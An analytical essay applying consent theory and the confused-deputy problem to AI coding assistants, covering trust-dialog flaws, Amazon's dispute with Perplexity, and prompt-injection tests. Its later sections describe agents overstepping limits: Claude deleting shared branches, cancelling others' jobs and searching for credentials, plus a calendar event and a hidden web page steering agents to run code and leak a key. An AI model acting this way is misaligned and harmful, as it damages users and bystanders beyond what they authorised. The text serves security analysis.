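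Dougherty starts from what people use consent for. The clerk can justify his behaviour by appealing to the bookkeeper's consent, and a justification is more useful if it rests on something he can point to. A defender of the intention account could reply that Dougherty has confused permission with a good excuse. If the clerk misreads her for excellent reasons, we should forgive him, but she still never agreed. This reply has some force when we ask what she has lost, because it seems harsh to tell her that she gave up a right without meaning to, but less when we ask what the clerk should do next, since he can only act on the evidence he has.

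Of the three accounts, Dougherty's is the closest to the Restatement, which also relies on outward conduct and a reasonable reading of it. Dougherty's account also suits approvals in software, where the evidence is usually a short prompt and a click. The software company writes the prompt, so it controls most of the evidence. If the prompt is about one payment, a click is good evidence that the user wants that payment but poor evidence that she wants anything else. The company may have described other consequences in a manual, or behind a general question such as whether she trusts a project folder, but pages she never opened are very little evidence of what she wants.

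### Ignorance and deception

According to the philosophy paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person gives valid consent only if she is competent, acts voluntarily and understands what she is authorising. She can't be required to understand every consequence, or nobody would ever validly consent to anything.

The bookkeeper can be mistaken in different ways. If she signs a payment order believing it is a delivery receipt, she doesn't know what kind of act she is authorising, and it would be odd to say she consented to a payment. If she knows it is a payment but has forgotten how little money she has, her consent is valid and she has made a poor decision. The case of the missing chair falls between these, because she knows she is paying an invoice but is wrong about what she is paying for.

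Ignorance can therefore limit what the bookkeeper's consent covers, or it can make her consent invalid, so that it permits nothing even if the act matches her words exactly. Suppose the thief's email reaches the bookkeeper herself, and she tells the clerk to pay the account named in it. The transfer is now exactly what she described, but her consent gives the thief no right to the money because he obtained that consent by fraud.

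Dougherty has argued in work on sexual ethics that deceiving someone about a "deal breaker", a fact that would have led her to refuse had she known it, undermines her consent. *Sexual Deception and Sexual Consent* (Tuckwell 2016) responds to this argument. The thief's identity is plainly a deal breaker, but the idea is harder to apply to trivial matters. If the bookkeeper would never knowingly buy from a supporter of a rival football team, and the supplier lies about his team, few people would call the payment a theft. One could count only lies about the exchange itself, but people won't always agree on what belongs to the exchange.

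Approval obtained by deception can still protect the person who acted on it, but not the person who did the deceiving. If the supplier knowingly billed her for a chair he never sent, he can't defend himself by pointing out that she approved the invoice. The clerk can, because he didn't know about the lie and did what she asked.

### Permitting an act and accepting a risk

The bookkeeper probably knows that thieves send emails with false bank details, and she has the clerk pay invoices by bank transfer anyway because it is quick. In one sense she has accepted the risk of invoice fraud, but she hasn't permitted anyone to defraud her. If the police catch the thief, he can't keep the money by arguing that she knew such things happened.

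Permitting an act gives another person a freedom they didn't have before. Accepting a risk means deciding to go ahead although something bad might happen, and it need not give anybody permission for anything. It may affect who bears a loss that was nobody's fault. If a bank's computers fail and a customer's payment arrives a day late, she can't reasonably complain to the clerk, because delays are part of using a bank.

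People can also agree to give up a claim against someone who is careless. The bookkeeper might tell the clerk that she won't hold him responsible if he is fooled by a false invoice. That would be a further agreement, which she doesn't make just by knowing the risk. A clerk who paid a suspicious account without checking couldn't defend himself by saying she knew about fraud when she hired him. If anything, her knowledge gave her reason to expect him to be careful.

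Arguments about AI assistants often confuse taking a risk, permitting an attack and releasing the assistant's maker from responsibility. A user who knows that an assistant can be fooled takes a risk by using it, but she doesn't permit a stranger to take her files. Whether the maker is still responsible depends on what it promised, how clearly it described the risk and whether it could have prevented the attack more easily than she could.

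### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a computing version of the problem of the altered bank details. The story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers to many customers at once. It involves a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run.

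Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. A customer running the compiler could name a file where it should write debugging information. Tymshare's staff also had it record usage statistics in a file in SYSX. Customers weren't allowed to change files in that directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file there.

The company also kept its billing records in SYSX. One day a customer gave the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging information. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler's licence allowed it to write there. The compiler then wrote its debugging information over the billing records, which were lost.

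The customer was entitled to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler was entitled to write in SYSX, so no one had broken into anything. As Hardy saw it, the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to keep the two apart. It should have used the customer's authority to write the customer's file and Tymshare's to write the statistics. Instead, it used Tymshare's authority to write to the file the customer chose. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which has legitimate authority and is made to use it for someone who lacks that authority.

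To protect the billing records, the operating system needed to check whether the person who chose that file was allowed to change it. Checking who gave the order to run the compiler wouldn't have helped, because the order came from a real customer who was allowed to give it.

The clerk who receives the false bank details is also a confused deputy. The bookkeeper did order the payment, and the clerk is allowed to use her account, so a bank that checked only those two facts would miss the fraud. But the thief supplied the account number. Each part of the order needs its own check, because a genuine instruction can contain a detail from someone with no right to supply it. An AI assistant that reads a stranger's file while working for its user faces the same problem.

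Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name. Customers had no permission to write to the billing file, so they would have no token for it. GNU's *confused deputy* notes that the problem can arise when designation (picking out a thing) and authorisation (permission to use it) are separate, and a capability joins them. The bookkeeper could do something similar at her bank by saving the supplier as an approved payee and letting the clerk pay only approved payees. The clerk then couldn't pay into an account named in an email until she had approved it.

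That precaution fails if she saved the payee from a false invoice, because the clerk would then pay the thief every month with her full approval. Capabilities don't fully solve the problem either. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines when a program is free of confused deputy attacks and proves that capabilities alone can't prevent all of them. For example, a user may properly give an AI assistant access to both her client list and her email. If a stranger then uses a piece of text to get the assistant to email the list, the assistant is using permissions the user granted, but in a combination the stranger chose.

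### Permission that isn't yours to give

So far the bookkeeper has been deciding about her own money. Suppose she tells the clerk to get a receipt from the supplier. She can give him the afternoon to fetch it, but she can't authorise him to let himself into the supplier's office after hours. Online, it is harder to tell which permissions are hers to give, because her account with the supplier is in some sense hers, but the supplier owns the computers that hold it.

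Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in court over a dispute of this kind. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet was logging in to customers' accounts without telling Amazon and presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves. Amazon had put up a technical barrier against Comet, and alleged that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. Amazon sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

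*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) supported Amazon's position. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a website could shut out another company even if users had willingly shared their passwords with that company, and that access was unauthorised if the company continued after receiving a formal letter telling it to stop, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet's assistant from Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*.

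The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August 2026 because it concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, not because it thought a customer could give permission on Amazon's behalf. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Comet runs on the customer's own machine, and only the browser there communicates with Amazon. The assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions on what to do next. The judges held that the customer accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant does not count as accessing Amazon itself, because the law applies to persons and the assistant is a tool "[h]owever advanced it is".

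The judges also worried that Amazon's theory might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access, because the same law can carry criminal penalties. American courts are supposed to read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused.

This makes the outcome depend heavily on how a company builds its assistant, even when the customer gives the same instruction and approves the same purchase. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, advises makers of such tools to avoid direct connections between their own servers and other companies' websites. If an assistant ran in a browser on its maker's servers, a court might decide that the maker was the one accessing Amazon.

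The judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and to the evidence before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Amazon again asked the court to restore the ban, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

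*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the judges. This could matter a great deal if it concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon, because the August decision rests on the finding that they don't communicate with Amazon directly.

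Amazon has also turned from hacking law to contract law. The evening before it filed the complaint, it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, because Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon compares such assistants to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objects that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said Muse can't see passwords.

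The Ninth Circuit's reasoning protects Perplexity by treating the customer as the one who acts, which may leave the customer exposed to legal claims. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue Perplexity's users. He sees a policy conflict. If websites can forbid visits as they please, people may break rules they have never heard of in ordinary life. But Amazon stated its wishes very clearly, and the law sometimes needs to support server owners.

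If the bookkeeper asks an assistant to buy office chairs through her Amazon account, she has probably agreed to two incompatible things. She has told the assistant to act for her on the site, but she has also accepted terms that restrict her from letting it, perhaps years ago and without reading them. Amazon has the better claim to decide who may use its computers. Its claim that she knowingly promised to keep her assistant away is much weaker, because she may not have read the terms. Similarly, a software maker can't infer much about what a user wants from a manual she never opened.

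## Does trusting a project folder authorise everything the project starts?

A trust dialog is a prompt where the user says whether they trust a project folder before a programming tool works in it. Tools show this prompt because a project folder can contain settings that launch programs, so opening a folder is much riskier than opening a text file. Since 2025, security researchers have argued with Anthropic, which makes the coding assistant Claude Code, over how much a user authorises by answering yes.

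### Settings that start programs

Programmers usually share a project as a repository, a folder whose history Git records, and they often copy one another's repositories. Many repositories include settings for programming tools so that everyone on a team gets the same tools. In Claude Code, a project can define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. It can also list MCP servers for Claude Code to launch. Anyone who can change the repository can change these settings. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out in *Caught in the Hook* (2026) that reviewers often give these settings less attention than the code because they look like mere configuration.

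Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, has the same problem, because a project can define tasks that run scripts. Microsoft's solution, described in Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, is to keep the editor in Restricted Mode until the user trusts the folder. In this mode, she can read and edit files but can't use AI agents, and the editor disables or limits tasks, debugging, terminals and many extensions. As of December 2026, an unfamiliar folder opens in Restricted Mode by default, with a banner that lets the user grant trust. The editor used to show a dialog first, and users can still turn that on.

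Attackers have already exploited folder trust. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) recounts a campaign, previously described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded programmers to copy and trust malicious projects. Visual Studio Code then ran a task defined in the project. The editor worked as intended, and the victims had said they trusted the folder.

### TrustFall

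*TrustFall*, a report by Rony Utevsky that the security firm Adversa AI published on 7 May 2026, describes a similar attack on Claude Code. The attacker puts two short settings files in a repository. One defines an MCP server, which can be any program or command, and the other approves that server in advance. When the user accepts the trust dialog, Claude Code starts the server before she has typed anything or the language model has chosen any action.

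The server runs with all of the user's permissions. Claude Code does not put it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. The server can therefore read anything the user can read, including login keys and source code from other projects, and it can keep a connection open to the attacker.

Anthropic's security documentation, as of November 2026, says that Claude Code shows a separate approval prompt for the servers that a project lists, although some sessions skip it. Utevsky's attack uses a second file to approve the servers before the prompt appears, so Anthropic in effect allows the project's author to make a decision meant for the user.

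Before version 2.1, the trust dialog warned that the project's list of MCP servers could execute code. It offered three choices: trust everything, trust the folder but leave its servers off, or refuse. Anthropic replaced it with a shorter one that begins "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The new dialog doesn't mention MCP or list what will start, and the user can no longer trust the folder without its servers. "Yes, I trust this folder" is already selected, so pressing Enter accepts it.

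Utevsky overstates the change a little by saying the dialog no longer mentions code execution, since the new text tells the user that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". But "here" is misleading, because a server can reach files anywhere on the computer. The user also can't know that a program will start as soon as she presses Enter, rather than when Claude Code next needs one.

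### What Anthropic takes the click to mean

Anthropic's security team declined the report as outside its threat model. According to Utevsky, Anthropic's position is that the trust dialog is the security boundary, and a user who accepts it consents to the project's whole configuration, including the servers and the file that approves them. On this view, only code that runs before she accepts crosses the boundary. Utevsky agrees that Anthropic may put its boundary where it likes, but argues that the user has not given informed consent because the dialog doesn't tell her what she is permitting. Anthropic did not respond when a reporter asked about this for Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

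Anthropic has a reasonable case if trusting a project means trusting the people who run it. A new employee opening her company's main repository expects her colleagues to have chosen the tools, will run their code within the hour anyway, and would probably find five more questions annoying. Her single approval can sensibly cover programs she has never heard of, just as general instructions to a clerk cover acts his employer didn't name.

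The case is weaker for someone who is still deciding. Suppose the bookkeeper downloads a free invoicing program as a repository and wants Claude Code to check whether it is safe. She can't use Claude Code in the folder until she accepts the trust dialog, so she has to say she trusts the project before she can find out whether she should. The only evidence of what she agreed to is that she pressed a key in response to a general question. The file that approves the server isn't evidence of her agreement, because the attacker wrote it.

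Utevsky also compares the server setting with bypassPermissions, which lets the model use its built-in tools without asking. If a project tries to turn on bypassPermissions, Claude Code shows a separate red warning with "No, exit" selected. Utevsky considers the server setting more dangerous because a hostile server starts without any decision by the model, yet this setting triggers no warning. Anthropic answered that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning is defence in depth on one surface and isn't evidence that the other is missing a boundary. That answer is consistent with Anthropic's threat model, but it doesn't explain why a user needs less warning about a stranger's program than about Claude Code's own tools.

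### Four dialogs compared

Adversa AI tried the same attack on three other coding assistants that people run from a command line: Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, accepting the dialog was enough to start the project's servers. Utevsky found that the dialogs differed in how much they told the user:

| Tool, May 2026 | Mentions MCP servers | Lists each server | Answer already selected |
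|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Adversa AI did not treat its finding as something to disclose vendor by vendor, because it concluded that this was not a flaw in one product. "It's a convention shared across agentic coding CLIs", its communications adviser told SecurityWeek for *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis*. The decision about disclosure doesn't quite follow from that, because each company controls its own dialog and could improve it alone, and the CVE Program has rules for a weakness that many products share.

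Google's current dialog gives the most information. Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* explains that the tool scans the folder, then lists its commands, servers, hooks, skills (instructions and resources for particular kinds of work) and any settings that override the user's own. It also flags dangerous settings, such as one that approves tools automatically. If the user declines to trust the folder, the tool still works in a "safe mode" that ignores the project's settings and connects to no servers. However, the same page says the feature is disabled by default, so the dialog may appear only for people who have already thought about the danger.

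Anthropic has kept the arrangement that TrustFall exploits. In its November 2026 documentation, Anthropic states that a copied repository can't approve its own servers in an untrusted folder. That protection ends once the user trusts the folder. According to the settings reference from the same month, a project's files can still supply the two settings that approve servers.

OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, has stricter controls on hooks than on MCP servers. It asks the user to review each hook and records the exact definition she approved, so a changed hook needs a new approval. But when Datadog Security Labs put an MCP server in a project, Codex started it as soon as the user trusted the folder, without asking her to approve the server. A user who has reviewed a project's hooks might reasonably assume that she has seen everything that will run.

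### Before the click and after it

Anthropic has accepted several reports about the trust dialog as vulnerabilities. In each of the four below, something happened before the user answered the dialog or without the user seeing it.

CVE-2025-59536 involved the same settings as TrustFall. Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security firm Check Point, found that a project could approve its own servers and that Claude Code then started them before the user could read the dialog. In their demonstration, a calculator opened on top of the unanswered dialog. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025 by making servers wait until the user accepted the dialog, but once the user accepted, a project could still approve its own servers.

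The same researchers found CVE-2026-21852, in which a project could redirect Claude Code's messages to an attacker's server. Those messages contained the user's API key, a secret that gives access to her Anthropic account, and Claude Code sent them before she answered the dialog. An attacker with the key could run up charges and reach files her colleagues had stored in a shared workspace.

Accounts of the fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu report that Anthropic made Claude Code wait for the user's answer before sending any requests, while Utevsky reports that Anthropic stopped projects from changing the address. If Anthropic only added the delay, a hostile project could still take the key after the user agreed to trust the folder, whereas stopping projects from changing the address would protect the user whatever she answered.

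In CVE-2026-33068, which Utevsky dates to March 2026, a project could skip the trust dialog by turning on bypassPermissions. In CVE-2026-40068, Claude Code followed a reference inside a hostile repository without checking it. If the reference led to a folder the user already trusted, Claude Code ran the repository's hooks without asking. According to Rapid7, a security company, the attacker had to know or guess the location of such a folder, and Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two more ways around the dialog, which Anthropic had patched by December 2025.

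The order of events is a good test for these cases. Users can't consent by answering a question they haven't seen, so code that runs before the trust prompt appears is plainly unauthorised. The test is also easy to apply, because a researcher can record the screen and show the calculator opening before the prompt, without arguing about what users understand.

The order of events is much less useful for showing that a user did consent, because a click that comes before an action may still cover very little. Anthropic accepted this in 2025. In July of that year, Donenfeld and Vanunu reported that hooks ran as soon as the user chose "Yes, proceed", so everything harmful happened after the click. They had expected another prompt, because the dialog at that time mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission".

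Anthropic published an advisory anyway, reproduced in Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning*. It said the dialog "did not properly document" that accepting would let Claude Code execute files without further confirmation. The company fixed this with a stronger warning that mentioned the project's servers. This appears to be the warning that Anthropic removed in version 2.1.

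That history is the strongest argument against Anthropic's verdict on TrustFall. Anthropic could reply that the 2025 dialog was misleading, because it implied that the user would get another chance to refuse, while the current one is only vague. This difference matters because a false assurance undermines consent more than silence does. But in its own advisory, Anthropic also criticized the 2025 dialog for leaving something out, and the current dialog leaves out much the same thing.

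### A stranger's change to a trusted project

A user can also trust a folder long before anyone writes the code that her decision is supposed to cover. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an open-source maintainer who trusts the project's folder on the first day and forgets about it. Months later, a stranger submits a correction as a pull request, which the maintainer can accept or reject. To review it, the maintainer switches the folder to the stranger's branch, a separate version of the project, and opens Claude Code. In the paper's test, Claude Code then started a server that the stranger had defined, even with no account signed in.

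Anthropic replied that this was working as designed. In its view, trusting a folder also covers whatever the user later brings into it, including other branches, so its threat model excludes "a malicious change to a repository you have already trusted". It added that Visual Studio Code's Workspace Trust works the same way.

Immersive Labs concedes the comparison but argues that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch anyone proposes for it. It also considers an agent riskier than an editor because opening a session can execute the project's content. That overstates the difference, since a trusted project in Visual Studio Code can run tasks too. The objection about branches is stronger. People can consent to things that don't exist yet, as an employer does by giving a clerk standing instructions, but Anthropic asks whether this is a project the user created. The maintainer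 can truthfully answer yes even though a stranger wrote the part that is about to run.

Some details of the test remain unclear. The author reports that the branch added only a list of servers and that no prompt appeared, but according to Anthropic's settings reference, an interactive terminal session asks about each server that no settings file has approved, with some exceptions. Anthropic's reply did not dispute the demonstration. A maintainer whose session shows the prompt has another chance to notice an unfamiliar server, though an attacker can give it a familiar name.

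### When nobody is there to click

Many projects use automated build systems, which test each proposed change on a separate machine. Anthropic publishes Claude Code Action, a tool that runs Claude Code in GitHub's build system to review pull requests and answer comments. The build machine has no terminal to show a trust dialog and no user present to answer one. It often holds secrets, such as the keys for publishing the software.

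In February 2026 the security firm Tenable reported that a stranger could exploit this by opening a pull request that defined an MCP server. Claude Code Action approved in advance every server a project might list, and it fetched the stranger's version of the project. When a project member asked Claude to look at the pull request, the server started and could read the secrets. An automatic trigger could have the same effect, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*.

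The report was initially closed as a configuration issue, according to the timeline in Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* (2026). After Tenable objected, Anthropic reopened it the same day, rated it low and later raised the rating to medium. Anthropic confirmed a fix on 24 March. Before starting Claude Code, Claude Code Action now replaces the stranger's settings with those from the base branch, the version the project's members have already accepted.

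This fix relies on consent from the right people. The stranger can't consent to the use of the project's secrets. The member who asked for a review wanted Claude to read the change, and whoever set up the build system wanted reviews in general. But someone with authority over the project chose to include the settings on the base branch. That is better consent than a click on a vague question, even though no dialog appears.

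Anthropic's two verdicts on pull requests are therefore hard to reconcile. It considers a stranger's change that starts a server to be a vulnerability in the build system, but outside the threat model on the maintainer's own computer. Anthropic can point out that the maintainer once accepted a dialog and then chose to switch branches, whereas nobody in the build system accepted anything. But the maintainer was only trying to review the change, like the member who asked Claude for a review.

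Utevsky's May report still described the attack as working through the official action. Anthropic had released its fix in March, so the test may have used an older version or a setup that the fix doesn't cover.

Anthropic also publishes a simpler base action that enforces no trust boundary. According to its documentation, whoever sets up the automated job is responsible for ensuring that the folder and the prompt are trustworthy. Anthropic directs people who handle strangers' contributions to Claude Code Action instead. Google's Gemini CLI is stricter. If its trust feature is on and nobody has trusted the folder, an automated run stops with an error until someone explicitly changes a setting to let it proceed. This adds one step for the person who sets up the job, and it makes clear afterwards who made the decision. But that setting trusts whatever is in the folder during that run, so it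 would not protect a job that fetches strangers' changes.

### What better consent would cost

The easiest improvement is to list what will start in the prompt that the tool already shows. The bookkeeper might well stop if she saw that an invoicing program would launch three servers before she had typed anything. But a list of names doesn't help much against a careful attacker, who can call a hostile server "linter" after a common tool for checking code. Showing the full command would be less misleading, but few people could tell whether it was safe.

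A list of settings that can run code is also unlikely to be complete. Claude Code calls Git automatically when it starts, and Datadog Security Labs found that a project's settings could make it run a program from the repository instead. The attack needed no hook or server. The researchers warn that ordinary settings can influence what runs in many ways, and that a reviewer has to find all of them because an attacker needs only one.

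Asking for consent to each server separately interrupts people more. If ten programmers share a project with three servers, they answer ten prompts with one trust dialog each, and forty if each person is also asked about every server. Each person would answer each question only once unless a server changed, so an established team would hardly notice. The extra prompts would mostly interrupt people who open several unfamiliar projects a day, who also have the most reason to be asked. Utevsky believes that developers already click through generic trust prompts dozens of times a week, in which case more prompts might only make them click through faster.

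Making refusal the default adds no prompts. It protects people who press Enter without reading, though those who want to accept have to press one more key. Visual Studio Code's banner removes an interruption, since a user who only wants to read the files can ignore it. This helps less with an AI assistant, because Restricted Mode turns agents off and a user who wants one will have to grant trust almost immediately.

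Utevsky's main proposal is to stop projects from approving themselves. Approval would have to come from the user's own settings, an administrator or the command that starts Claude Code. Anthropic already applies this principle to the names in a model menu. It ignores a project's attempt to change them, so that "a repository you clone can't relabel the picker". It is difficult to see why those names should get this protection and the power to start programs should not. LangChain's *DANGEROUSLY_ENABLE_PROJECT_MCP_SERVERS* describes a coding tool that already works as Utevsky proposes. It lets the user approve a project's servers in advance but does not accept approval from the project's own files.

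The change would be less convenient for teams, because each new member would have to approve the shared servers. It could also backfire if users tired of the questions changed their own Claude Code settings to approve every server in every project, including hostile ones. Claude Code Action contained that setting when Tenable examined it. Approving servers by name is narrower, but an attacker can reuse a name, as LangChain warns in the documentation for its own tool. Utevsky would therefore also require a one-time approval for each new server, even when the user's own settings allow it.

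Administrators can avoid the problem by setting rules that neither a project nor an employee can override. Help Net Security quotes Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's technical chief, as saying that his firm has not often seen companies do this. People who work alone could apply the same settings to their own machines, but only if they know about the danger.

For branches, Immersive Labs proposes that Claude Code record the settings files when the user grants trust and ask again if they change. A maintainer would then learn if a stranger's pull request had altered the list of servers. These prompts would be better targeted than those in most of the other proposals, because they would appear only when there is something new to decide. Immersive Labs admits that legitimate changes would also cause prompts and that some people would click through them. The check would also miss changes to a script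 that an approved setting runs, as Codex's review of hooks already does.

Restoring the old option to trust a folder without its servers would be less burdensome than adding any new prompt. The bookkeeper could then ask Claude Code to inspect the invoicing program without starting its bundled servers. She would still be exposed to the project's hooks and to tricks like the false copy of Git, so Datadog Security Labs advises opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no valuable passwords or keys.

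## May an assistant do whatever the task seems to need?

People often give an AI assistant a goal and let it work out the steps. The bookkeeper might ask it to sort out her calendar or get a program working, and if she had to list every step, she might as well do the job herself. But an instruction like that gives the assistant little idea of which tools it may use, whose requests it may act on, or what it may delete.

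### "Take care of it"

In February 2026 the browser security firm LayerX reported a test of how Claude handled an instruction of this kind. The test used Claude Desktop Extensions, MCP servers that people can install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, the extensions run outside any sandbox, with full privileges on the user's computer. The user's request began "Please check my latest events in Google Calendar" and ended "and then take care of it for me".

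One calendar event, called "Task Management", contained instructions to download code from a public repository and run it. Claude read the event through its connection to Google Calendar, then carried out the instructions through Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands on the user's computer. It didn't ask the user to confirm anything. An attacker who could put such an event in the user's calendar could therefore have taken over the computer without having to hide the instructions.

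LayerX rated the severity at 10 out of 10 and counted more than 10,000 affected users. The attack needs both a calendar connection and an extension that can run commands, so the number of people exposed may be lower.

Anthropic declined to fix the problem because it "falls outside our current threat model", Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports. The company described MCP in Claude Desktop as a local development tool whose users choose which servers to run and what those servers may do. A spokesperson added that the victim would need to have intentionally installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". In CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026), a company spokesperson says that the security boundary depends on "the user's configuration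 choices and their system's existing security controls".

Roy Paz of LayerX replied that rival products behave differently. He had tested Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, and told CSO Online that they ask for permission before an agent goes beyond the user's explicit instruction. His comparison suggests that Anthropic could have added such a question, but the comparison isn't quite fair if Claude's user had switched the questions off. Paz also called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each layer of an AI tool.

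LayerX asks only for explicit, informed consent, at least once, before information from a calendar reaches a tool that can run code. Anthropic could answer that the user gave this consent when she installed Desktop Commander and turned off its prompts. The disagreement is then about what that permission covered. Her choices are good evidence that she didn't want Claude to keep asking about commands for her own tasks, but poor evidence that she wanted it to run commands for whoever sent her a calendar invitation. She may never have thought of her calendar as a way for strangers to give Claude instructions.

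Anthropic's advice to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software doesn't help much here either. Neither the calendar connection nor Desktop Commander was malicious, and both worked as intended. She would have found nothing wrong by checking each one carefully unless she had also thought about the two together.

Other commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic could have prevented this. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, told CSO Online that nobody can fix agents' ability to chain actions together: "That's their purpose." Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, said the result was predictable when an agent can, without anyone's confirmation, pass data from a harmless source to a tool that runs code. He pointed out that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code. Ben Alta is right about chaining in general, but Anthropic could still require confirmation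 for the few chains that end in running a stranger's program.

### Did the user adopt the stranger's instructions?

LayerX argues that a human assistant would have understood the request to be about scheduling conflicts, but that reading is probably too narrow. If the bookkeeper had put "send the March invoices" in her own calendar, "take care of it" could reasonably cover sending them. She asked Claude to act on her events as well as read them, and some events contain tasks.

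But under the agency-law test, a clerk would need good reason to believe that she wanted him to run an unknown program on her computer, and an event written by somebody else wouldn't give him that reason. If she had written the event herself, he might well have authority to run the program. So Claude needed to consider who had written the event and how much damage its instructions could do, as well as what she had said.

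*Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) describes a test for 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems. The user in this test went further in adopting a stranger's text, giving Google's coding tool Antigravity a link to a web page and telling it to "do what this says". The page looked empty in a browser, but its code contained instructions disguised as a repair procedure for broken software. Antigravity followed them, collected a secret key that the testers had planted on the computer, and sent it to the attacker's server. Google already lists data leaks from Antigravity as known issues.

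Although the user had told the agent to follow the page, she hadn't adopted its instructions, because she couldn't see them. Similarly, if the bookkeeper tells her clerk to do what a supplier's letter asks, she hasn't agreed to any paragraph written in invisible ink.

Suppose instead that the page had been a visible installation guide whose last step sent the key to a "verification" site. Programmers often follow strangers' guides without reading ahead, and it would be silly for an agent to reject every step because the user hadn't written it. She is using the guide to install the program, so the agent may download the program's files but not give away her key. In the 0DIN test, the visible page gave no hint of what she wanted, so the agent should have asked her.

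Antigravity asked the user for permission to generate a "visual debug token", but showed her neither the command nor the address that would receive the data. She said yes. As Odson and Morris put it, the agent asked her to approve its description rather than the action. Her approval is evidence that she wanted a debug token, whatever she took that to be, but not that she wanted to send anyone her key.

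### Harm without an attacker

An assistant can also exceed its instructions when nothing it has read is deceptive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this overeager behaviour. The assistant understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes a step the user wouldn't have approved. Anthropic adapted its examples from an internal incident log.

In one example, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a group of shared machines. Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. In a third example, Claude got a login error partway through a task and began searching settings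 and files for other credentials without asking whether it could use them.

A threat model built around an adversary fits these cases poorly. Nobody attacked the user who wanted old branches removed, and Claude could already delete them, so there is no vulnerability by Raymond Chen's test. Yet a colleague could still lose a month's work. Removing Claude's ability to delete branches would prevent the accident, but also the cleanup the user asked for.

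Probability also matters more for accidents than for attacks. A security engineer worries about even a rare weakness because an attacker will look for it and use it. Nobody is trying to make Claude misread "cancel my job", so the frequency of that mistake matters much more. An engineer can exclude some attackers from a threat model, but can't say in advance which accidents to exclude, because an overeager agent may take any step that seems useful.

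Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent might be overeager, or it might make an honest mistake, such as thinking that a shared database exists only for testing. A stranger might have hijacked it through prompt injection, or it might be pursuing a goal of its own. Only prompt injection requires an outside attacker. Auto mode, the feature Anthropic built around this list, tries to block the action whatever the reason. That makes sense at the moment of the decision, because the branches would be lost in all four cases.

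### Real websites, October 2026

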